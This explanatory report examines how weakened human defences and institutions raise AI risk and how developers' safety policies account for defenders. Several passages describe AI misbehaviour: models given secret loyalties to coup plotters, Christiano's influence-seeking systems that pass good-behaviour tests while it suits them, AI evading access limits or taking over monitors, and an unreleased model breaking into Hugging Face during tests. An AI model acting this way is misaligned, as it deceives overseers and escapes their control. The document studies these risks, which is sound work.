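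A weak health service therefore plays a different role from the factory password at the water utility, which let the attacker in. It mostly increases the harm from a biological attack that has already overcome the hardest steps, so the AI capability needed for those steps stays about the same. Some of the earlier obstacles are also defences, such as companies' checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and these could weaken too. The Federation of American Scientists lists public health plans among the ways to build resilience but cautions that resilience is no excuse for neglecting risks that people could prevent earlier. Natural outbreaks can happen without anyone overcoming these obstacles, so a country has good reason to rebuild its health service even if no one ever uses AI in an attack.

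### Why seizing power takes cooperation

A person who tries to seize power illegally needs other people's help. Courts can declare an order unlawful, which gives officials legal grounds for refusing it. Legislatures can withhold money or remove a leader from office. Civil servants with secure jobs can decline to make illegal payments or hand over private records, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Each check forces the plotters to persuade, threaten or replace more people, any of whom might reveal the plan.

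President Yoon Suk Yeol tested South Korea's institutions in December 2024, when he declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Within three hours, 190 lawmakers had got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not done so. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, found that the lawmakers had been able to vote partly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. If machines that followed orders had replaced those soldiers and police, the lawmakers would not have had the benefit of that reluctance.

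*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove a safeguard against coups by replacing the people whose cooperation they need. It describes three dangers. Leaders could build a workforce of AI systems loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone at an AI developer could give a model a secret loyalty that survives when governments and armies start using it. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The paper focuses mainly on AI that matches or surpasses human experts in such fields, which is far beyond modest capability.

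### How weaker checks lower the AI ability required

Suppose an illegal order must pass through ten offices, each of which decides independently and can stop the order by refusing. The plotters can replace the people in some of these offices with AI that always obeys, and they will act once they have at least an even chance of success.

| Chance that each office refuses | Chance of success without AI | Offices that AI must replace |
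|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 20% | 11% | 7 |
| 10% | 35% | 4 |
| 5% | 60% | 0 |

Where political checks are strong, people plotting to seize power need AI that can do the work of nearly every government office, probably including the army's, but a leader who has already filled many posts with loyal people needs AI for only a few of the easiest jobs. Those may be desk jobs such as reading intercepted messages, which AI can take over much sooner than it can replace soldiers. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff to watch some 16 million people, and with AI, far fewer staff could handle much of the reading and filing.

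The last row illustrates the main objection, that institutions fail for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's allies in Venezuela enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with supporters. They did this without AI, although AI may help such rulers stay in power. As with break-ins, AI makes the most difference where the defences are damaged but still strong enough to stop people who aren't using it.

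The table also leaves out how people influence each other. An officer is more likely to refuse an order after seeing others refuse, so a few early refusals can stop a coup that the table would give a good chance, while early obedience can make everybody else give in. AI systems might refuse too. If plotters replaced nine of the ten offices in the first row with a single model that refuses illegal orders 95% of the time, their chance of success would be 0.05 × 0.7, or 3.5%, which is hardly better than with people. But if that model had a secret loyalty to the plotters, all nine checks would disappear at once, in a common-cause failure. (People could also lose influence gradually as they hand more decisions to AI, without anyone planning a coup.)

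Staff numbers are an even poorer guide to the strength of these checks. An agency could stay independent after losing a third of its staff, or its staff could lose the legal protections that let them refuse orders even if nobody leaves.

### Fewer people tracking foreign influence campaigns

AI could also help a foreign government or a small group manipulate voters. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible defences by when they act. Making election interference a crime could deter it. Labels that show where a video came from could stop it from misleading voters. If it does mislead them, a public investigation or, in extreme cases, a new election could limit the damage. The paper gives these measures as examples and does not estimate how likely such manipulation is or how well the measures would work.

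The United States has lost several of the bodies that identified and exposed foreign influence campaigns. The State Department's Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew it, and the department shut its successor the following April. In February 2025, the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA put staff who worked on election misinformation on leave. That August, the Director of National Intelligence called the Foreign Malign Influence Center redundant and announced that other offices would take over its main work. The administration said that parts of this work had led to censorship of Americans or abuses of government power. Whether or not that is right, the changes reduced the country's absolute capacity to track foreign campaigns.

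An incident from the 2024 election gives some idea of what the country has lost. A video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, destroying ballots marked for Donald Trump. County officials announced the same day that it was fake, and federal agencies attributed it to Russia the next day. The county could still expose a similar fake today, because its staff know what their own ballots look like. They would have more trouble finding out who had made the video or whether the same people were targeting other counties.

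The evidence that such campaigns change election results is weak. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady et al., 2023) combined a survey of about 1,500 Americans with data on the posts they could have seen before the 2016 election. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and the researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's attitudes or votes. But the study covered only one platform and left out the emails that Russia stole and leaked. It was also too small to detect a tiny effect that could decide a close election. Trump's 2016 victory depended on three states that he won by a total of about 78,000 votes, or 0.6% of the votes cast there.

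In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the surprise winner. Nobody has shown how many of his votes came from the campaign and how many from anger at the established parties. The annulment shows that a court can order an election rerun even when a campaign's effect on the vote is unproven. A rerun is expensive and may itself reduce trust.

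AI could make future campaigns more effective than these. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had people discuss an election with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by around ten points. These effects are large by the standards of political advertising, but the participants had agreed to take part in a study and to talk to the chatbot. A foreign campaign would have to get millions of voters into similar conversations while rival campaigns tried to do the same.

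## Can AI weaken the defences meant to contain it?

AI can weaken a defence while appearing to strengthen it. Staff who rely on an AI tool may get worse at working without it, employers may train fewer people to replace those staff, and many defenders may come to depend on the same few models. There is little direct evidence that staff lose skills, and it is mixed. The case for the other two effects is mostly theoretical, as are the larger arguments that people could slowly lose influence over their institutions or that AI systems could fail together in a crisis.

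### Doctors who used AI and then worked without it

In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The tool switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before it arrived and the three months after, counting how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

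The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

On days when the tool was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. A clinic that compared its AI days with its other days would therefore have concluded that the tool helped, even though both rates were below the 28.4% the doctors had managed before they had it. (The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance.)

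The study does not show that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

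Much of the fall also came from five of the 19 doctors. The rate for these five, all women, fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about two percentage points. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas (the growths most likely to become cancer) per examination as before.

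A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used the tool and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

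Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using the tool. If so, a hospital that lost its AI in a cyberattack would perform like the Polish clinics at first and like the Norwegian ones later, though nobody knows how long the recovery would take.

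The timing of AI failures matters because attackers can choose when to attack. Suppose a security team spots 70% of intrusions before it adopts AI and 90% with it, but after years of relying on the tool would spot only 50% without it. If the AI fails at random on 1% of days, the team still spots 89.6% on average. Random failures would have to affect more than half of all days for the team to do worse than it did before adopting AI. But an attacker who can disable the AI before intruding faces a team that spots only 50% of intrusions, down from 70% before it adopted the tool.

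Reliance on the AI can also weaken a human check while the AI is working. If the AI misses 10% of attacks and a reviewer independently catches 80% of those, 2% of attacks get through, but this rises to 6% if the reviewer approves half of the AI's verdicts without looking. Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, pointed out that a reviewer who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend the decision, so agreeing may feel safer.

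Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to the loss of skill. Regular practice without AI may not be enough. The Polish doctors already did nearly half of their examinations without it, and if AI did cause their decline, that much practice failed to prevent it.

### Where the next experts come from

Most experts learned their job by doing routine work, such as sorting alerts or checking samples, under somebody more experienced. AI can do much of that work, so an employer may see little reason to hire beginners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls part of this problem "anticipatory disinvestment". Companies and workers have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, even if AI cannot yet do the job. With fewer trained people, employers then need AI more.

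The damage would take years to appear. Suppose an agency has 100 experts and loses five a year to retirement. It takes on ten trainees a year, and half of them qualify after five years, so the number of experts holds steady. It then halves its intake because AI has taken over the routine work. For the next five years the agency saves money and still has 100 experts, because earlier trainees are still qualifying. After that, the number of experts falls by 2.5 a year.

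If the managers notice after ten years and restore the old intake, the agency will have 87 or 88 experts. The number will keep falling for another five years, to 75, and the old intake will then only keep it there. The agency can't fill the gap by rehiring, as a government could try to do after laying off qualified staff, because it never trained the people it is missing.

Seventy-five experts might be enough if AI does the rest of the work reliably. The shortage would then matter only when the AI failed. AI might also help beginners learn faster, but in the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors learned little that lasted from the tool. They found polyps in 39.5% of examinations while using it, up from 31.9%. When they stopped using it, they did no better than before, after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

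Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect less training, but they don't report how many junior posts employers have cut. The effect on defenders could therefore be large or negligible.

### Many defenders, few models

Defenders who use the same AI model share its mistakes, which is another route to common-cause failure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even limited systems can be hard to control when enough institutions use them for important decisions. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how many institutions share a model.

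Suppose 100 utilities use AI to detect intrusions, each utility's AI misses one type of attack in 50, and a national team can help ten utilities at a time. If every utility has a different model with different blind spots, an attacker who tries one type of attack on all of them gets into two on average, and the chance of getting into more than ten is less than one in 100,000. If they all use the same model, the average is still two, but one type of attack in 50 gets into all 100 utilities, ten times as many as the national team can help at once.

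Real attackers would choose their type of attack deliberately. They could buy the same model, practise against their own copy until an attack got through, and only then attack a real utility.

Sharing a model also has advantages, because the supplier can fix a blind spot for all 100 utilities in one day and a small waterworks gets the same protection as a large one. Buying from five suppliers would reduce the danger less than it seems, because companies often train their models on similar data and in similar ways. But even partly different models could keep some utilities running and able to help the others.

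The three problems make each other worse. When a shared model fails, every utility has to fall back on its own staff at the same time. If those staff are out of practice and their employers have trained few others, no utility can spare staff to help another.

### Losing influence one step at a time

Voters, workers and customers are defenders too, because they can correct institutions that start to harm them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose this power without any AI system trying to take it. Their argument has six steps:

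1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also just by being needed. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated.
3. As AI does more of the work, institutions need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
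4. Institutions already reward some harmful behaviour, such as making products addictive, and AI can pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The damage spreads from one system to another. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing workers can lobby for laws that help them replace more.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or change course, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

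The second step is the least familiar, because people have always been needed. Kulveit and colleagues note that American workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. Their closest example of a government that can do without its citizens is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes and tends to be less accountable to the public. The comparison is limited because even these governments need human soldiers and officials. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, so strong institutions may survive when a government loses one kind of dependence on its citizens.

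Some remedies could move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need. But they then rely on the government for that income, and it no longer needs their taxes.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In real societies, people who lose out organise and fight back, and Jedlička expects this to slow, divert or reverse the use of AI. Kulveit and colleagues consider such resistance, but argue that competition will push aside companies and countries that hold back, and that those who profit from AI will use their money to shape laws and public opinion.

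Both sides could be right at different times. A strike works while the employer cannot replace the strikers, so resistance is most likely to succeed early. But at that point the harm is still small and fewer people see a reason to resist. Jedlička also warns that the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause serious social conflict, which would further strain the institutions that have to manage the change.

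Weak defences play a large role in this argument, but only part of it applies to modest AI. The decline does not require a sudden jump in capability and could begin with systems that are ordinary for their time. The last step, however, would require AI that outcompetes people at almost everything institutions need them for.

### Failing together in a crisis

A slow loss of control can leave a society more vulnerable to a sudden one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how many small disruptions could gradually reduce a society's resilience until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a detailed scenario of this kind in *What failure looks like* (2019).

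In Christiano's scenario, companies, police forces and governments have handed much of their work to AI systems, which developers trained by rewarding good results. Some of these systems may have come to seek influence for its own sake. They would score well too, because doing a job well tends to bring more work. Tests of good behaviour would not expose them while behaving well serves their interests. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems but found it "very plausible" that it would by default.

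A few systems fail visibly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. People fix these small failures, and if they fix them well, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to take the larger danger seriously. Meanwhile, they grow more dependent on automated systems, until society could not recover if many of these systems failed at once. From then on, the influence-seeking systems have less reason to behave as people want.

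Christiano expected the catastrophe to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when society is least able to recover. In his scenario, a few systems respond badly to the shock, which creates conditions the others were not trained for, so they fail too. People also make mistakes because they are frightened. They are left with influence-seeking systems that they cannot get rid of.

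The risk is much greater if a crisis makes AI systems more likely to fail together. Suppose a serious crisis occurs in one year out of ten, and many AI systems fail together in one ordinary year out of 20. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide about once in 200 years. If a crisis raises the chance of a joint failure to one in two, they would coincide about once in 20 years. A safety test in a calm year would not reveal this increase.

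The scenario combines two kinds of failure, and only one needs advanced AI. Fairly simple systems can fail when conditions change, but if no influence-seeking systems were left afterwards, people could switch off the faulty ones and rebuild, as they do after other disasters. Christiano makes the same distinction. Modest AI and a weakened society could therefore cause a terrible breakdown together without the permanent loss of control that the scenario is mainly about. The AI agents that reached real systems in 2026 with no malicious user behind them are also a long way from systems that behave well for years while they wait for a crisis.

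### One malfunction away

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research offer a simpler account that requires neither a war nor AI systems that seek influence. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which one malfunction is enough to cause a loss of control, and compare it to sitting on a powder keg.

Human choices could weaken the defences against AI. A company or army might give an AI system wide powers because it misjudged the risk, thought the benefits justified the risk, or feared falling behind a rival. An AI system could also weaken the defences itself by getting round the limits on what it can use.

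The trigger for loss of control is a malfunction, which could be misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its makers did not intend, or an ordinary fault. Stix and colleagues give the example of a GPT model that, when asked about one rare string of characters, explained the word "distribute" instead. This did no harm, but nobody had predicted it. They argue that developers cannot rule out such faults in advance, even if they solve misalignment, so most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control.

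That conclusion depends on how the yearly risk changes. If the chance of losing control is h every year, the chance of avoiding it for n years is:

(1 − h)ⁿ

With a constant h above zero, this falls towards zero as the years pass, so loss of control is certain in the end. It may not be certain if h falls or if society can leave the state. The table shows four invented cases:

| Yearly chance of losing control | Chance within 100 years | Chance of it ever happening |
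|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% at first, then halving every ten years | 14% | 14% |
| Always 1%, but with a 5% chance each year of leaving the state for good | 17% | 17% |
| 1% in year one, 0.5% in year two, 0.33% in year three, and so on | 5% | 100% |

The second and third cases show that an eventual loss of control does not follow from the state of vulnerability alone. In the last case, the risk falls towards zero, but too slowly to prevent an eventual loss of control. Even so, the chance that it had happened would not reach 50% for about 10³⁰ years. The inference may therefore have little relevance to any period that people care about, even where it is valid.

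Stix and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the risk would fall so smoothly. Each new model, use or permission changes the danger, so a safeguard that worked last year may not work this year. The commercial and military pressures that led society into that state would also make it hard to leave, or might soon draw society back into it. If each period of vulnerability carries the third case's 17% risk, the chance that at least one of four such periods ends in loss of control is about 52%.

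Defenders can also affect the yearly risk directly. Suppose AI systems have ten dangerous malfunctions a year and safeguards contain 999 out of every 1,000. The chance of losing control is then about 1% a year, and the cumulative chance reaches 50% after about 69 years. If the safeguards weaken until they contain only 99 out of every 100, it reaches 50% after about seven years, with the same AI and the same number of malfunctions. Stix and colleagues likewise conclude that a society in this state should try to hold the danger in "perennial suspension", with emergency plans, tests before release, limits on what AI systems can do, and close monitoring.

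This partly supports the view that weak defences set the threshold for catastrophe. The people who deploy a system choose its access and permissions, and a system that already controls a city's pumps needs little capability to do harm with them. But Stix and colleagues are writing about highly advanced future systems. They do not know how much capability a state of vulnerability requires, and they do not estimate the risk.

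### Would a sufficiently superior AI beat any defence?

If an AI system were far more capable than the people guarding against it, better defences might make no difference. Guards can block only the attacks they think of, and such a system could find others, persuade someone to help it, or take over the monitor. Christiano similarly argues that attempts to suppress influence-seeking systems work only while the defender understands more than the system does. A defender could use AI to keep up, but that AI might be seeking influence too.

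It is reasonable to assume that even the best defence would fail against a capable enough AI system, although nobody knows how capable that is. Some defences, such as mathematical proofs about software, do not get weaker as the attacker gets smarter, and an AI system needs access to equipment, money or people before it can cause physical harm. But a proof covers only one route, and nobody can list every route that a much more capable system might find.

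Even then, defences matter over a range of attacker capability, from the level needed to beat a neglected defence to the level needed to beat the best one people could build. In the earlier formula for a single barrier, with 1,000 attempts a year and a limit of one success in ten years, an attacker reaches that limit with a capability about 9.2 points below the strength of the defence. If a neglected defence has a strength of 6 and the best possible one has 20, defences decide the outcome for attackers with a capability between −3.2 and 10.8.

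How long attackers take to cross this range depends on how fast AI progresses. If they gain one point a year, they take 14 years, and raising the best defence by two points adds two years. If they gain seven points a year, they take two years, and the same improvement adds about three and a half months.

Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes a "sweet spot" near the top of this range, where AI is capable enough to greatly improve safety research, cyber security and protection against disease, but countermeasures still prevent it from taking power from humanity. Stronger countermeasures widen the sweet spot, and AI can help build them. Carlsmith is unsure whether society will benefit from this period, especially for long, and warns that it would be dangerous because the countermeasures may be all that prevents a takeover.

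The top of the range also applies to each attacker separately. If one laboratory builds a system that could beat any defence, and it stays under control, most criminals will still be using cheaper models that a good defence can stop.

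## How do current AI risk assessments treat the defender?

Current risk assessments examine the AI model in detail and mostly take outside defenders as given. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all mention defences in their safety policies, but none commits to measuring them or to reassessing a model because hospitals, utilities or governments have become easier to attack. The risk organisation SaferAI goes further by estimating the harm attacks would cause, but its estimates also depend on how well AI scores in tests.

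### From a test result to a safeguard

AI developers usually work out which abilities a system would need to help cause a very large harm, and set a capability threshold at that level. They then test new models and add safeguards to any that reach it. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so the $3 billion attack on Change Healthcare would fall far short.

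Astra went through this procedure in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, after a few days of tests and advice from experts, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra did. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes one safeguard, a monitoring system that checks every token (a short piece of text) the model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring increases the computing power used by about 20%.

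The procedure fails if a developer misjudges its model. During internal security tests, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin reports that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do and so had not been monitoring it.

The procedure can also fail when a developer measures a model's abilities correctly but overestimates the defences against them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches none of the company's capability levels, because it should then lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. In the earlier single-barrier example, a utility with a defence of 12 could tolerate attackers with an ability of up to about 2.8. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 2.8, and the utility's defence then falls by half a point a year for three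 years. A new model that raises attackers' ability to 2 would pass the test. But the utility can now tolerate only 1.3, so it can expect a successful attack about every five years, twice as often as its regulator allows.

Lawmakers have built on AI companies' policies, so if those policies leave out the defender, the laws may too. GovAI names California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that drew on the policies.

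### Where outside defences appear in the policies

Anthropic's policy dates from July 2026, Google's from April 2026, and OpenAI's from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting its policy in August 2026 but still used the 2025 thresholds to classify Astra in September.

Outside defences have the clearest role in Google's advice on protecting a model's weights, the numbers that would let a thief run a copy. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, Google recommends level "2+" on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. This level is meant to stop insiders and well-funded criminals but not the strongest states. Google argues that automated cyber defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from a theft, so stronger security is probably not worth the lost innovation. It makes a similar argument about models that could manipulate people on a large scale, citing the "viability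 of social defenses".

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google makes the opposite argument. Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so a stolen model could do great damage. Google still recommends the same level, 2+, because the people whom the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it.

Google's hope for cyber defence depends on what other organisations do. A large software company may well use AI to protect itself in time, but many organisations are already slow to install fixes, and a small waterworks may have nobody to run the new tools. Google names no indicator of defensive capacity that would lead it to change its recommendation.

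OpenAI's High threshold for cyber security, like its Critical one, refers to the target's defences. A model reaches it if it can automate a whole operation against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI worries about such a model because it might upset the current balance between attackers and defenders. Staff cuts among defenders could upset the same balance without changing the threshold.

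OpenAI also considers defences when it decides which risks to track. One of its five criteria is that the harm must be immediate, or that nobody could feasibly repair it. A slow harm that institutions can repair therefore does not qualify, even though those institutions may later lose the ability to repair it. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, saying that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that the risk did not meet its criteria. Its framework now leaves out a risk that depends heavily on the condition of outside institutions, although OpenAI's other rules still ban political manipulation.

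Both OpenAI and Anthropic promise to help outside defenders. OpenAI's safeguards include contributing to better cyber defence and pandemic preparedness. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons at least as harmful as COVID-19. For such models, Anthropic will identify the most worrying routes to an attack and send policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. This could be valuable, but Anthropic does not make release depend on anyone carrying out the recommendations.

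Anthropic's policy has three other thresholds, which cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. None covers cyberattacks, the area with the most evidence of modest attackers beating weak defences. Anthropic says its usage policy and other work deal with risks that this policy doesn't cover.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI comes closest to accounting for the defender. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have only "moderate capacity" for acting on their own and deception. A system could therefore cross the threshold without becoming more capable if a company gave it more access. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a system might tamper with the training of its successors.

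Where Anthropic itself is the defender, its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, examines the company's defences at length. It covers how Anthropic monitors its models, isolates them during training and reviews changes to code, and it has a section on the limits of these measures. Developers can therefore assess defences they own, but they say much less about the utilities, laboratories and public agencies that would have to cope if a developer's safeguards failed.

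Developers do revise their thresholds. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023, and in 2026 it rewrote the thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for automated research. Its change log gives several reasons for these revisions, such as tracking a threat more closely, but none is a change in outside defences.

OpenAI discusses society's defences more openly in its advice to governments, which describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give cyber defenders an advantage that could soon disappear. If that is right, the same model may be much more dangerous after the window closes, but no threshold in the Preparedness Framework becomes stricter at that point.

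### Six steps for working out what a model adds

A developer could agree that defences are weak and still argue that its model makes little difference. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that an AI system adds to a stated baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to test such arguments for models whose weights anyone can download. It has six steps:

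1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without these models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The third and fifth steps are about the defender, and they can change the answer substantially. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year against a group of utilities and existing defences stop 99%, so 10 succeed. A new downloadable model doubles the attempts to 2,000, so 20 succeed and the model has added 10 successful attacks a year. If the utilities can use the same model to stop 99.5% of attempts, only 10 succeed and the model has added none. But if staff losses had already reduced the share they stop to 98%, 20 attacks would succeed without the model and 40 with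 it, so the model would add 20.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed past research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues judged that risk low in some cases, including the automated search for software flaws, where people already had good tools. That judgement, made about early 2024, is out of date because AI now finds flaws faster than maintainers can repair them. They expected such changes, writing that the risk would evolve as "model capabilities and societal defenses evolve". Even an assessment that follows all six steps can therefore go out of date, and people need to repeat it when defences change as well as when a new model comes out.

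### How total risk can climb unnoticed

The answer also depends on the baseline, and the three companies use different ones:

| Developer | Baseline for what AI adds | When other companies' models count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The best AI models of 2023, for new chemical and biological weapons | When it defends a decision by pointing to the risk that other AI systems already pose |
| OpenAI | The tools available in 2021, for known chemical and biological weapons | When a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards |
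| Google | A world without generative AI, for misuse | When it judges whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable |

Comparing a model with a fixed baseline in the past, such as the tools of 2021, measures the whole effect of AI. If a developer instead compares its model with a world that already contains other dangerous models, the assessment leaves out the risk those models added. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year before any release, and a developer may release a model that raises the current chance by no more than a tenth. If each model raises it by exactly a tenth, every release passes, but the chance reaches 0.26% after ten releases and 0.67% after 20. A rule that allowed no more than a doubling of the original 0.1% would have stopped the eighth release.

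Several companies can together produce the same result even if each releases only one model. Five developers might have equally capable models, any one of which would raise the yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.3%. The first release adds 0.2 percentage points, and the other four add almost nothing because attackers already have what they need. Once all five models are out, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would not help, although withdrawing all five would cut the risk by two-thirds.

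The companies know about this problem. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now says it will admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. If the total risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead by arguing that its models add little to it, the company must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

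OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These rules make it harder to lower standards quietly, but they do not limit total risk, and OpenAI would presumably judge the "overall risk" of its change with the rival's model already available.

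Declining defences can hide in the baseline in the same way. Suppose a town suffered one successful attack a year in 2021, when its defences were strong and attackers had no useful AI. Today it has weaker defences and faces attackers with AI:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defences of 2021 | 1 | 2 |
| Defences of today | 5 | 8 |

An assessor who tests the AI against the old defences finds that it adds one attack a year, while one who tests it against today's weaker defences finds that it adds three. Neither figure includes the four extra attacks a year that the weaker defences would allow even without the AI. A developer can reasonably leave those four out of a decision about one model. But if every assessment is a decision about one model, nobody counts them, and the town still has eight attacks a year instead of one. Fixing the baseline at the tools of 2021 doesn't solve this,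 because it doesn't specify which year's defenders those tools would face.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

Estimating total harm directly would avoid some of these problems. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried this for SaferAI in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They object to relying on capability thresholds because a developer that never measures risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it. Tests of single abilities also miss how those abilities combine and what happens between the AI's output and the harm. They point out that nuclear power and aviation moved from qualitative judgements to numerical risk estimates.

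They built models of nine kinds of attack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. Each model has four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by 20%, the expected damage more than doubles, to about $41 million. An assessor who looked at one factor at a time might think AI had made little difference.

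An attack's chance of success depends on several steps. Murray and colleagues divide each attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code there. Small improvements across the steps compound. If an attack has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it works about 3% of the time. If each step's chance rises to 60%, the attack works nearly 8% of the time.

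The researchers first estimated each factor for a world with little or no use of AI, based on threat reports and past attacks. Then they asked how the factors would change if AI could solve increasingly hard tasks from two sets of tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For one kind of attack, nine security experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. To cover more ground, the researchers also had language models act as experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. Finally, the researchers ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random from the ranges many times and calculates the damage each time, to estimate the average total damage and how uncertain it is.

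In seven of the nine models, the best AI of the time increased the risk. The estimated risk was significantly higher still for AI that could reliably solve every task in both sets, and those estimates are probably more relevant now because AI has improved a great deal since 2025. In the models, AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse, and no single factor explained most of the increase in risk.

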